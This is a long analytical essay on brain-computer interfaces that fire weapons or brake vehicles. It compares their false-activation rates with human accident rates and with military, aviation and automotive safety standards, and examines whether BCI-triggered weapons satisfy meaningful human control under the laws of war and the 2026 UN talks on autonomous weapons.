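Confirmation requests would stay rare if the system made them only before firing. The display could also show the confirmation mark in a different place each time, so the gunner has to look for it. Airports keep screeners alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. In a simulator, developers could similarly add pending shots that the gunner never ordered and count how many the gunner confirms.

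## What failure rate would be acceptable

People sometimes fire guns by accident or press the wrong pedal in a car. A BCI that controlled a gun or a brake would not have to be perfect, but it should make such errors no more often than a person using a hand or foot. Engineers also work to numerical safety limits for fuzes, aircraft and cars, and some of these limits require far lower failure rates than people achieve.

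### Shots that police officers did not mean to fire

In the 1990s German courts tried several police officers whose pistols had gone off and injured or killed someone. The courts wanted to know whether anyone could involuntarily pull a standard police trigger, which takes four to six pounds of force. According to *Involuntary Firearms Discharge*, by Heim, Niebergall and Schmidtbleicher, the physiologist Roger Enoka testified in Frankfurt in 1995 that this could happen in three ways. An officer who grips a struggling suspect with one hand may involuntarily tighten the other hand around the gun. An officer who loses balance may clutch the gun harder. A startled officer can clench both fists in under 200 milliseconds.

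The judges objected that nobody had shown these contractions to be strong enough. Heim and colleagues then fitted pressure sensors to the grip and trigger of a pistol and had 34 randomly chosen officers respond to a staged incident. Seven of them put a finger on the trigger, but all 34 said afterwards that they had not.

In a second experiment, 25 people held the pistol while making movements such as jumping. Ten kept a finger on the trigger while jumping on both legs at less than full effort. Two of them pressed hard enough to fire the pistol when cocked (22 newtons), and one of those two hard enough to fire it uncocked (56.9 newtons, or about 13 pounds). *Towards an Understanding of Involuntary Firearms Discharges* (Heim, Schmidtbleicher and Niebergall, 2006) reports that leg movements carried a greater risk than movements of the free arm. The participants were students, and only four had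 handled a gun before.

A third experiment tested startle. Officers confronted a man with a knife on a replica street. As a second man stepped out of a bank empty-handed, an instructor fired a gun behind the officer. Of the first 66 officers analysed, four (6%, 95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 15%) fired within 300 milliseconds of the bang. All four already had a finger on the trigger.

These four shots may not all have been reflexes. Slow-motion video showed a whole-body startle in only one case. Two of the officers later wrote that they had fired at an armed or shooting man, although he had not yet drawn his gun, so they may have mistaken the bang for an attack. The figure is still a useful benchmark, because a BCI that fired on more than about 6% of sudden bangs would do worse than these officers. The BCI experiments described so far did not measure that percentage.

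### How often guns go off by accident

In reports of real accidents, by contrast, startle plays only a small part. John O'Neill and colleagues first studied 137 unintentional discharges by US police. According to the Force Science Institute, where they worked, officers were doing routine tasks with the gun in 60% of cases, such as unloading or holstering it. In 24%, another physical effort made the trigger finger contract.

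Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* (2018) summarises the team's next analysis, which covered 171 more reports from four police agencies. Startle contributed to 4% of them. In one of these cases, an officer fell while jumping a ditch and fired a shotgun, and the blast startled a partner into firing a rifle. Someone was injured in 20% of the reports and someone died in 8%. Muscle contractions caused by another movement accounted for 80% of the fatal cases.

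These percentages describe the accidents that officers reported, so they don't show how often accidents happen. Nobody keeps a national count of them in the United States. The Associated Press found 1,422 unintentional discharges at 258 agencies since 2012, but it called its review incomplete.

Heim and colleagues cite a count of 62 unintentional discharges by New York City police in 1990. If about 26,000 officers each worked 1,800 hours that year, the rate was roughly 1.3 discharges per million hours on duty.

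That figure is somewhat too favorable to people, because a police pistol spends most of a shift in its holster, whereas a BCI gun might be ready to fire for hours. If officers had a gun in hand for only one-thousandth of their time on duty, and every accident happened then, they would have fired by accident about once in 750 hours of handling. The implanted click detector's six false activations an hour would still be about 4,600 times that rate.

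### Drivers who press the wrong pedal

In the 1980s many drivers reported that their cars had shot forward while they were braking. In a 1989 review of these cases, the psychologist Richard Schmidt argued that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A foot aimed at the brake lands in a slightly different place each time, and occasionally on the wrong pedal. The driver is startled by the surge and, convinced that the foot is on the brake, presses harder.

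The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that pedal errors cause about 16,000 crashes a year. Americans drive about 90 billion hours a year, so that is about one crash per six million hours. Drivers must press the wrong pedal more often than this, because some notice in time and others have nothing in front of them to hit.

The Berlin group's braking detector produced almost two false emergency stops an hour. For these stops to cause no more crashes than pedal errors do, at most about one in 11 million could end in a crash. The detector might still be worthwhile if its earlier braking prevented more crashes than its false stops caused.

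### What a BCI would remove and what it would add

A BCI would prevent some of the accidents in O'Neill's reports, because a gun without a trigger could not go off when someone holstered it carelessly or fell into a ditch. But it would cause other accidents. A gun left live while the headset was being calibrated could fire when the operator imagined the movement as instructed.

A BCI would also not prevent deliberate shots at the wrong person. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 people with non-lethal training ammunition faced role players before taking a close-combat course. Six shot an unarmed but aggressive role player, two shot an unarmed passive one, and one person shot both. A BCI that worked perfectly would have carried out all those shots. Any false activations would add to such mistakes, so matching the human rate of accidental discharge is a minimum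 requirement.

### Limits in existing standards

Armies tolerate far fewer failures from ammunition than from soldiers. The US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) sets the safety rules for fuzes, the devices that set off warheads. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) lists the standard's limits for launched munitions. The chance of a fuze arming before launch must be no more than one in a million. The limit rises to one in 10,000 between launch and the round leaving the tube, and to one in 1,000 from then until the round reaches a safe distance. The first limit is the natural comparison for a BCI weapon set off by a reflex, because nobody has yet decided to fire.

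Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, traces the rule to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. It was meant to give an army a reasonable chance of firing its whole stockpile of an item without a death. The engineers reasoned that two independent safety features could each fail once in 2,500 times and together still meet a target of one failure in five million. Gladstone points out that the rule allows a risk orders of magnitude lower than those people accept in daily and military life. His explanation is that soldiers who accept being shot at still refuse to be hurt by their own weapons.

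*MIL-STD-882E* (2012, amended in 2023), the US Defense Department's general system-safety standard, rates each hazard by severity and by probability over the life of an item instead of setting a single acceptable failure rate. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". In the standard's example scale, such a hazard is a high risk if its probability is at least one in 1,000, a medium risk if it is below one in a million, and a serious risk in between. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. For software, the standard relies on stricter analysis and testing instead of an estimated probability of failure.

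Aviation regulators ask that each failure condition that could bring down an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

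For cars, the strictest target in ISO 26262 is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million operating hours. The target covers random faults such as a broken circuit. A decoder can mistake a flinch for a command without any broken parts, so it could meet this target and still fire a weapon by accident. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such errors but leaves developers to set and justify their own targets.

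| Standard | What the limit covers | Strictest figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A mishap that could kill, over the life of one item | Under 1 in a million |
| MIL-STD-1316 | A fuze arming before launch | 1 in a million fuzes |
| Airliner certification | Each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | About 1 in a billion |
| ISO 26262 | Random hardware faults that defeat a safety function, per operating hour | Under 1 in 100 million |

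The units differ because people use the products differently. A fuze may sit in storage for 20 years and works once, so engineers count fuzes instead of hours. An airliner exposes its passengers to risk for as long as it flies, so engineers count hours. The choice of unit matters for a brain-controlled gun. If the gun had a working life of 5,000 hours, a limit of one unintended shot in a million lifetimes would equal one in five billion hours, five times stricter than the airliner figure.

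### The gap in powers of ten

One unintended shot per million operating hours is a reasonable first target for a BCI gun. That rate is close to the rough estimate for New York police officers and a thousand times looser than the limit for airliners. The table compares the target with the detectors described earlier, assuming that each false activation fires the gun and that a mission lasts four hours.

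| Detector | False activations an hour | Per mission | Powers of ten above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, limited to one a minute | 60 | 240 | 7.8 |
| Implant, four votes | 6 | 24 | 6.8 |
| Implant, seven votes | 1.7 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Two independent steps, each at 6 an hour | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

Each figure in the last column would be three higher for the airliner limit. The first three rows come from measurements, and the fourth is a calculation that assumes the two steps never fail for the same reason.

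Ordinary improvements would not close gaps of this size. The implant at four votes has a tenth as many false activations as the EEG detector, and moving from four votes to seven cut them by about another factor of three. A decoder with a tenth of the implant's false activations would be a major advance, but if it controlled a gun, it would still fire the gun by mistake two or three times in every four-hour mission.

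### Different limits for steering, braking, marking and firing

Just as a speller can tolerate more errors than a wheelchair, as Jiménez and Rodríguez note, some functions of an armed vehicle can tolerate more than others. If R is the highest acceptable number of deaths an hour from false activations, and h is the chance that one false activation kills someone, then

highest tolerable rate = R / h.

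Suppose R is one in a million. Crashes on US roads kill about 40,000 people a year, or roughly one for every two million hours of driving, so this value of R is not especially strict. The values of h in the table are guesses that show how the limit changes with the harm.

| Function | Assumed chance that a false activation kills | Highest tolerable rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an image for a person to check | 1 in 10 million | 10 an hour | 5 an hour (DARPA's sentry system) |
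| Steering at walking pace, with obstacle avoidance | 1 in a million | 1 an hour | 6 an hour (implant, four votes) |
| Emergency braking in traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 hours | Almost 2 an hour (Berlin simulator) |
| Firing a gun | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 6 an hour (implant, four votes) |

On these assumptions, marking is already good enough, steering is within a factor of ten of acceptable, braking needs to improve about twentyfold, and firing would have to improve about 600,000-fold. The order of the four functions is more reliable than the numbers, because it depends mostly on how easily someone can undo each mistake.

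The acceptable failure rate also depends on the conditions of use. A wrong turn at 36 kilometres an hour beside a column of infantry could easily kill someone.

### When a missed command costs lives

A soldier whose gun stays silent may die, so the calculation has to include missed commands too. The expected number of deaths an hour is

H = λh + c(1 − s)m,

where λ is the number of false activations an hour, h the chance that one of them kills, c the number of genuine commands an hour, s the sensitivity, and m the chance that a missed command leads to a death.

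The click detector's two spelling settings show how the formula works. At seven votes, the detector produced 1.74 false activations an hour and detected 94.9% of commands. At four votes, it produced 6.03 an hour and detected 97.8%. Suppose an operator gives one command an hour. If the command is to stop the vehicle, assume that a missed stop leads to a death one time in 100 and a false stop one time in 100,000. If the command is to fire, assume that a missed shot and a false shot each lead to a death one time in ten.

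| Command | Votes | Deaths from false activations | Deaths from missed commands | Total per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 7 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Stop | 4 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Fire | 7 | 174 | 5 | 179 |
| Fire | 4 | 603 | 2 | 605 |

The more sensitive setting is better for stopping and much worse for firing. A threshold of four votes is better than one of seven only when the ratio cm/h is greater than about 148. That ratio is 1,000 for the stop command and 1 for the fire command, so a vehicle that accepted both should use a different threshold for each.

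With these figures, the implant would be worse than having no gun. Without a gun, every needed shot would be missed and 100 people would die per 1,000 hours, compared with 179 with the implant at seven votes. This result depends heavily on where the gun points, which affects how often a false shot kills someone. If fewer than about one false shot in 18 did, the BCI gun would lead to fewer deaths than no gun. Having no gun is the right comparison only when the operator has no other way to fire. An ordinary trigger misses hardly any commands and rarely goes off by accident, so an able-bodied gunner would do better with that.

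The formula counts a missed command as final, although a gunner can usually try again. If misses were independent, two in a row would occur only 0.3% of the time with seven votes. The formula also gives every death the same weight, although an army might weigh the deaths of its own soldiers, enemy fighters and civilians differently.

### How much testing would prove it

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If false activations occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

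λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

By the statistical rule of three, 100 hours without a false activation gives a 95% upper bound of three false activations per 100 hours. Showing that a gun fires by mistake no more than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years of continuous use. A thousand operators would take 125 days if they wore headsets around the clock, or just over two years at four hours a day. One false activation during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

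Published BCI tests are much too short to show that a device meets an acceptable failure rate. Candrea and colleagues report that the man with the implanted click detector used the original version for 626 minutes over three months. Even if it had made no errors in those ten and a half hours, the result would have shown only that it produced fewer than one false activation every three and a half hours.

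Developers of self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem. In RAND's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

BCIs are also harder to test because each operator's decoder is different. Three million hours of testing spread over 1,000 people would show that the average failure rate was low, but a few people could have rates far above it. If the decoder needs recalibrating every day, as one of the implanted cursor systems did, the test also has to cover the whole calibration procedure, not just one set of weights.

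Testing two confirmation steps separately would save time only if their failures could be assumed to be independent. In that case, with a five-second window, each step could produce a false activation once in 37 hours and the pair would still meet the target. About 112 hours of testing without a false activation would be enough for each step. Without that assumption, testers would also have to show that no more than one false activation in about 27,000 trips both steps together. That would take some 80,000 false activations with none shared, or about three million hours of testing at one every 37 hours.

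Fuze engineers avoid this problem by not relying on the software. According to Redington, the US Army's fuze safety board tells designers to assume a failure probability of around 100% for software and microprocessor logic. Safety then has to depend on something else that must happen before the warhead can go off, such as the release of a mechanical lock that opens only under the forces of launch. Redington calls software-controlled triggers a perfect example of where this method applies.

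For a BCI gun, the method would assume that the decoder always outputs "fire", so a physical switch or lock would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit alone. Engineers know how to build and test such parts, and an older edition of the fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires that manual safety features minimise unintended operation. But the BCI would then contribute nothing to safety, and someone would have to operate the switch.

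Long recordings of operators giving no commands would still be useful, and soldiers could make them cheaply by wearing headsets during ordinary duties. Developers could test each new decoder on the same recordings, but the recordings could not show how operators react once a decoder starts moving a real gun.

### Why field rates may be worse

The rule of three applies only if the test resembles actual use. A very strict detector is especially vulnerable to a change in conditions. Suppose its scores in the no-control state follow a bell curve, it makes ten independent decisions a second, and its threshold is set to produce one false activation in a million hours. If fatigue or a loose electrode then widened the spread of the scores by 20%, the detector would produce a false activation about once in 1,200 hours, roughly 850 times as often. At a lenient threshold, three standard deviations above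 the average, the same change would multiply false activations by less than five. Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, but the lowest laboratory rates are still likely to rise by the largest factor when conditions change.

Signals can also drift without an obvious cause. When the implanted click detector began to miss clicks on day 118, Candrea and colleagues found no fault in the hardware or software, no change in the man's strength, and nothing new on a brain scan. The replacement detector had a median of 0.20 false activations a minute, or 12 an hour. When the researchers simulated regular retraining on his spelling sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 47 to about 400 false activations an hour. The man was seated in a laboratory for all these sessions.

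Even walking makes EEG harder to read. In *How about taking a low-cost, small, and wireless EEG for a walk?*, Debener and colleagues (2012) had people listen for rare tones while sitting indoors and while walking around a university campus. Software identified single P300 responses with 77% accuracy indoors and 69% outdoors. That is encouraging for a cheap headset, but the error rate rose by about a third in an undemanding test.

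Kline and colleagues (2015), in *Isolating gait-related movement artifacts in electroencephalography during human walking*, measured the voltages that movement alone produces in the electrodes. They placed a silicone swimming cap between the scalp and the electrodes to block brain signals, then recorded people walking on a treadmill. The voltages grew with walking speed and differed between people and between electrodes, and the cleaning methods tested did not completely remove them. A tracked vehicle on rough ground would shake the electrodes and cables harder and less predictably than walking does.

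Fatigue also affects performance. Käthner and colleagues (2014) had people use a P300 system for a long session while listening to competing voices. Users were more tired and performed worse in the last run than in the first. The P300 was also smaller when the listening task was harder. On a weapon, a weaker P300 would mainly cause the system to miss commands, but an engineer who lowered the detection threshold to compensate would increase false activations.

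Fear is the hardest condition to test, but it also impairs people using ordinary weapons. *The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance* reviews experiments in which police officers faced opponents who could shoot back. The officers fired sooner, hit less often and shot more unarmed targets than under low threat. A fair trial would therefore compare BCI operators with soldiers who use a trigger in the same live-fire exercise, so that both groups are equally frightened.

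## Whether a decoded command amounts to meaningful human control

A gun could meet every numerical limit on accidental shots and still fire before its operator had made a decision. Lawyers and diplomats discuss this problem in terms of meaningful human control, a contested standard for how much human judgement a use of force requires.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes began with two cases they thought most people would reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control. In the second, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without really knowing what is going on. A gun that fired on an evoked potential would come close to the second case, except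 that the person would not even press a button.

Neither states nor scholars have agreed on how much control is enough. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal analysis of BCI weapons, describes three positions. Some scholars want a person to give every command to attack ("in the loop"). Most want a person to at least supervise each attack and be able to stop it ("on the loop"). Others think that designing and testing the weapon properly can provide enough control ("out of the loop").

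### What governments have agreed so far

The main US policy, the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or specify a level of judgment. Developers must also minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, test weapons under realistic conditions, and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

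A false activation that hit someone would be the kind of failure the directive is meant to prevent. But the directive requires extra review by senior officials mainly for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. A vehicle that fired only on decoded commands would probably not need that review, because on paper an operator orders every shot.

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A few months earlier, delegates had debated what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental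 Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

By the time the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, the wording had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. Greece preferred the earlier wording too, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The difference could matter for a BCI, because software that fires when a soldier's brain reacts to a picture is under a sort of control even though the soldier has made no judgement.

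The treaty's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this text. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on such rules, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

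The drafters seem not to have had brain signals in mind. BCIs do not appear in the US directive, the December 2025 draft, or the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in paragraph 25 of the experts' final report.

### Whether the UN definition covers a brain-controlled gun

Paragraph 25 covers weapons that, together with linked equipment, can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It is unclear whether an evoked potential counts as intervention. The word suggests something a person does, but an evoked potential is involuntary. If an involuntary response does count, the definition would have a strange loophole, because an army could take an autonomous gun outside it by using a soldier's evoked potential as the trigger signal.

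An active BCI normally falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because deliberately imagining a movement is clearly an intervention. The hard case is a vehicle whose software finds and aims at targets and waits only for the decoder to output "fire". A false activation would then complete an attack in which no human had taken part. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. A literal reading might include this vehicle. But counting faults as capabilities would be odd, because a guided missile with a defective launch circuit would then also be an autonomous weapon.

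In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that equipment merely able to feed information into a targeting process might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review, because the final text only requires the components to operate together, while earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. An EEG headset that marks interesting images for an analyst could be one example, if another machine used those marks to choose targets.

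### The soldier as part of the weapon

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also gave the campaign group its name. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the US military reviews new weapons under its own rules. Koecke thinks the duty arguably binds all states as customary law.

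Koecke first asks what the reviewers should review. She concludes that a soldier using a BCI does not become a weapon, just as a man with a gun fused to his hand would not. The soldier can still look, think and stop. But she counts the soldier as part of a weapon system, and so as a means of warfare, because the weapon cannot work without that soldier's brain. An enemy who captured the operator could not use the weapon as he could a captured rifle.

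This comparison is not convincing by itself. A pistol with a fingerprint lock also works for only one person, and nobody would call its owner a means of warfare. The label also carries some risk. Gielas, a Cambridge-affiliated researcher who writes on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, warns that implants might recast soldiers as components of weapons and weaken their legal protections. Koecke tries to avoid this by treating the soldier as both a combatant and a means of warfare, with no loss of combatant status.

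Her case against reactive BCIs does not depend on the label. The headset, decoder and armed vehicle would be new means of warfare either way, and reviewers could not judge them without studying how they behave when connected to a person.

### Koecke's case against the reactive BCI

Koecke compares two ways of controlling a machine gun on an uncrewed ground vehicle. With the active BCI, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. With the reactive BCI, the soldier sees a rapid series of images of the surroundings. The gun fires as soon as the system detects the brain's response to a target, about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears.

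She tests both against two rules of war. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

In her view, the active BCI gives the soldier meaningful control because the soldier can hesitate and look again. She borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier with an active BCI can watch him a little longer. With a reactive BCI, the soldier's brain may respond to the rifle, and the soldier's weapon will then fire.

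Experiments give some support to this worry. Koecke notes that people do well with flashed images when they only have to spot whether a combatant is present. In a 2017 study for the US Army, Marathe and colleagues asked participants to engage people carrying guns and spare people without them, and median error rates ranged from 5% to 12% depending on the set-up. If the same rates applied to unarmed people alone, a gun triggered by those responses would fire at 5 to 12 of every 100 unarmed people shown to the operator.

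Koecke doesn't treat meaningful human control as a separate legal test, because the protocol does not mention it. She uses the term as shorthand for whether an operator can make a weapon comply with the two rules. A soldier who intends to attack only lawful targets has control if that intention leads, with reasonable certainty, to attacks on lawful targets only. A soldier with a reactive BCI can neither predict when their brain will trigger the gun nor veto the shot once it has.

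A developer might answer that testing can make the weapon predictable. Soldiers could use it in a simulator and later judge each scene again without time pressure. The developer could then cite the results if the soldiers' involuntary responses nearly always matched their considered judgements. Koecke replies that the protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and a test before deployment cannot fulfil that duty once and for all. During the operation, the army could take the obvious precaution of letting the same soldier decide consciously. Since the reactive BCI can at best do as well as that soldier, an army that chose it would be accepting an avoidable risk to civilians.

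Such testing could also miss rare disagreements. Even if a soldier's two judgements agreed on all 300 scenes tested, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%. The simulator would have to contain scenes as misleading as the man with the wolf.

An army might argue that it needs the speed. Koecke answers that a ban would slow both sides equally, and that an army whose own weapons speed up combat cannot use the faster pace as an excuse. The first answer is weaker, because an enemy might ignore the ban or use fully autonomous guns instead.

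Reactive BCIs aren't especially fast. Koecke writes that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could, but image-recognition software can process dozens of frames a second, and the P300 takes about a third of a second to appear. A gun triggered by the P300 would therefore fire more slowly than an automated one, and with less care than a person would take. This undercuts Koecke's premise about speed but strengthens her conclusion, because it leaves the reactive BCI with little military advantage to weigh against the risk.

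Koecke's last step is to apply a three-part model of control by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik. The operator must understand the weapon and the situation, be able to decide whether to use the weapon, and be able to adjust it and abort an attack once it is in use. A trained soldier with a reactive BCI can meet the first two conditions. The soldier can also shut the system down at any time, but not in time to stop a shot their brain has just triggered. Koecke concludes that the reactive BCI is unlawful in itself, whatever the circumstances of a particular attack.

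Some lawyers would not go that far. Koecke admits that the duty to take precautions might apply only when an army plans a specific attack. A state could then lawfully develop and buy reactive BCIs, but would have to take care in using them. She also cites William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer and a leading writer on weapons law, among those who would leave proportionality out of weapons reviews because it depends so much on context. The Red Cross's guide to such reviews includes it. If Boothby is right, the reactive BCI would have to fail the review on distinction alone. It probably would, because the example of the man with the rifle concerns distinction.

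### The active BCI is not lawful by definition

Koecke's approval of the active BCI assumes that the decoder activates only when the soldier consciously orders it to. No decoder described so far does that. Her definition of control also requires that a command lead to the intended shot, but not that every shot come from a command. At its faster setting, the implanted click detector would detect nearly every command from a gunner who rarely fired, yet about half of the gun's shots would be unintended. The gunner could not veto those shots, because there would be no decision to reconsider, and would first learn of them when the gun fired.

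Deliberation could even cause an accidental firing. The soldier in Koecke's example fires by imagining pressing a button, and Koecke relies on the soldier's freedom to reflect before doing so. But someone who reflects on whether to press a button may well imagine pressing it. If the decoder can't distinguish this from a command to fire, a soldier who reflects first is at greater risk of firing by accident than one who doesn't.

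Koecke's argument from precaution also applies to the active BCI. She rejects the reactive version because a safer method can do the same job at least as well. For any soldier with a free hand, an ordinary trigger or a remote-control button is likewise safer than an active BCI and works at least as well. An army could answer that the soldier needs both hands for something else, and sometimes that will be true. It would still have to show that this need justified the extra accidental shots, and Koecke demands the same kind of justification for the reactive BCI's speed.

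An active BCI weapon is not necessarily unlawful. Rifles sometimes go off by accident and remain legal, and an accidental shot is not an attack directed at a civilian. But weapons reviewers consider normal or expected use, and a handful of unintended shots on every mission would be part of that use. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and a gun that often fires when nobody has chosen an objective comes close to that description. Koecke makes a similar point when she imagines a machine gun spinning uncontrollably on top of a vehicle that someone steers blindly. The bullets are ordinary, but reviewers would have to consider how the gun is controlled.

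### Adding a second look to a reactive BCI

The reactive BCI that Koecke rejects fires as soon as it detects an evoked potential, but the signal can be used without firing immediately. DARPA's sentry system used the same kind of signal to mark images, which the operator then looked at again. If a gun could fire only after that second, conscious look, the soldier would again control the moment of command, and Koecke's objection would no longer apply. She acknowledges that dividing BCIs into active and reactive is a simplification and that researchers are already combining the two.

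Designs with a delay fall in between. Suppose the system shows the target for one second and fires unless the soldier cancels. The soldier formally has a veto, but only one second to see the image, notice that the man is standing over a dead wolf, decide to hold fire and cancel the shot. As with error signals, the lack of an objection would not show that the soldier approved.

| Design | What starts the shot | Chance to stop it | Result if one follows Koecke's reasoning |
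|---|---|---|---|
| Active BCI with a perfect decoder | A conscious command | Until the decoder registers the command | Lawful |
| Active BCI with false activations | Sometimes nothing the soldier decided | None when the activation is false | Depends on how often it happens |
| Reactive BCI that fires at once | An involuntary response | None | Unlawful |
| Reactive BCI that fires after a delay unless stopped | An involuntary response | As long as the delay | Depends on whether the soldier has time to judge |
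| Reactive BCI that only marks targets for approval | A conscious approval | Until the soldier approves | Lawful, if the approval step is reliable |

Even in the last design, the soldier sees an image that the system has already marked as a target, and the mark seems to come from the soldier's own brain. This is a weakness because people tend to go along with what a machine suggests. The GGE on LAWS draft asked states to reduce this tendency, known as automation bias, as much as possible.

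### Whether obeying the law requires words

The legal scholar Gregor Noll made a more radical objection in a 2014 article on weapons and neurotechnology. According to Koecke, Noll holds that a person judges proportionality by arguing with themselves in words and giving reasons. On this view, a response that comes before conscious thought contains no such argument, so a soldier whose brain fires the gun directly is not applying the law, even if every shot hits a lawful target.

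Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason this way either, and don't put the law into words before each shot. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol describes proportionality as above all a matter of common sense and good faith, with a fairly broad margin of judgement. Koecke allows that a person might judge proportionality unconsciously. She objects instead that the soldier could not guide, predict or veto the result.

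The reply seems right but incomplete. If every lawful shot required conscious deliberation just before firing, a rifleman who returned fire in half a second would be breaking the law, and no army or court takes that view. Much of the reasoning has usually happened beforehand, when commanders wrote the rules of engagement and soldiers trained on them.

Noll's position is harder to dismiss if it is read more narrowly, as requiring that somebody be able to reason about a shot if a reason to hold fire turns up. Koecke ends up close to this position. She defends the veto partly by linking it to Noll's inner argument, as a last chance to check whether the man is fighting or has only shot a wolf. The rifleman who fires in half a second still has that chance until his finger moves. A soldier using a reactive BCI that fires at once loses it before knowing there was anything to decide.

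### Control over the whole targeting process

Many governments and lawyers think that all of this puts too much weight on the last signal. A soldier who launches a homing missile doesn't control the moment it strikes, and an artillery crew may never see the target that someone else has chosen for it. The human judgement lies in choosing the target, the weapon, the place and the time. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the UN experts in September 2026 that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. A transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia calls human control important but wants states to decide its forms and methods themselves.

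The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 largely reflected this approach. Its measures included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself. They also included a responsible chain of command and a way to deactivate the weapon in good time. A commander could apply all of these to a BCI gun. For example, the gun could be live for only ten minutes, only within a sector where reconnaissance had found no civilians, and for only three rounds.

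Such limits would reduce both the number of accidental shots and the chance that one kills a civilian. In a sector containing only enemy armour, it would matter little to civilians whether the soldier had consciously ordered a particular shot.

But the whole-process view depends on the weapon carrying out what people in the process have decided. A missile flies because someone launched it, and an artillery crew fires because someone gave an order. When a decoder misclassifies a flinch as a command, the gun fires although nobody at any stage decided that it should fire then. Good planning can limit the damage, but it cannot replace that decision. The argument is also weaker for close combat with people moving in and out of view, where BCIs would seem most attractive, because a commander cannot decide much about such a fight in advance.

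On the same view, BCIs may be more promising as a way to stop weapons that already act on their own. Gielas suggests that the brain's responses to errors and to violations of social norms could give autonomous systems additional human feedback. An autonomous drone that broke off its attack whenever the supervising soldier's brain registered a mistake would be under somewhat more human control than one without this feature. A false alarm would stop an attack unnecessarily. If an error went undetected, the drone would continue its attack, as it would have without the feature.

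Whether a BCI brake gives a soldier more control depends on how the army uses it. Commanders who trusted the brain signal might give each soldier more drones to watch, or remove the ordinary stop button, and the soldier would then have less control than before. A soldier who had only a fraction of a second to object to an attack, and did not, might also seem to have approved it. A BCI brake is therefore easier to defend as an addition to existing controls than as a reason to relax them.

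### What a weapons review should ask for

Article 36 doesn't prescribe tests, so reviewers must decide what evidence to demand. The December 2025 draft recommended legal reviews and realistic simulations without requiring them, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called on states to turn the text into a binding treaty. The July 2026 draft included requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

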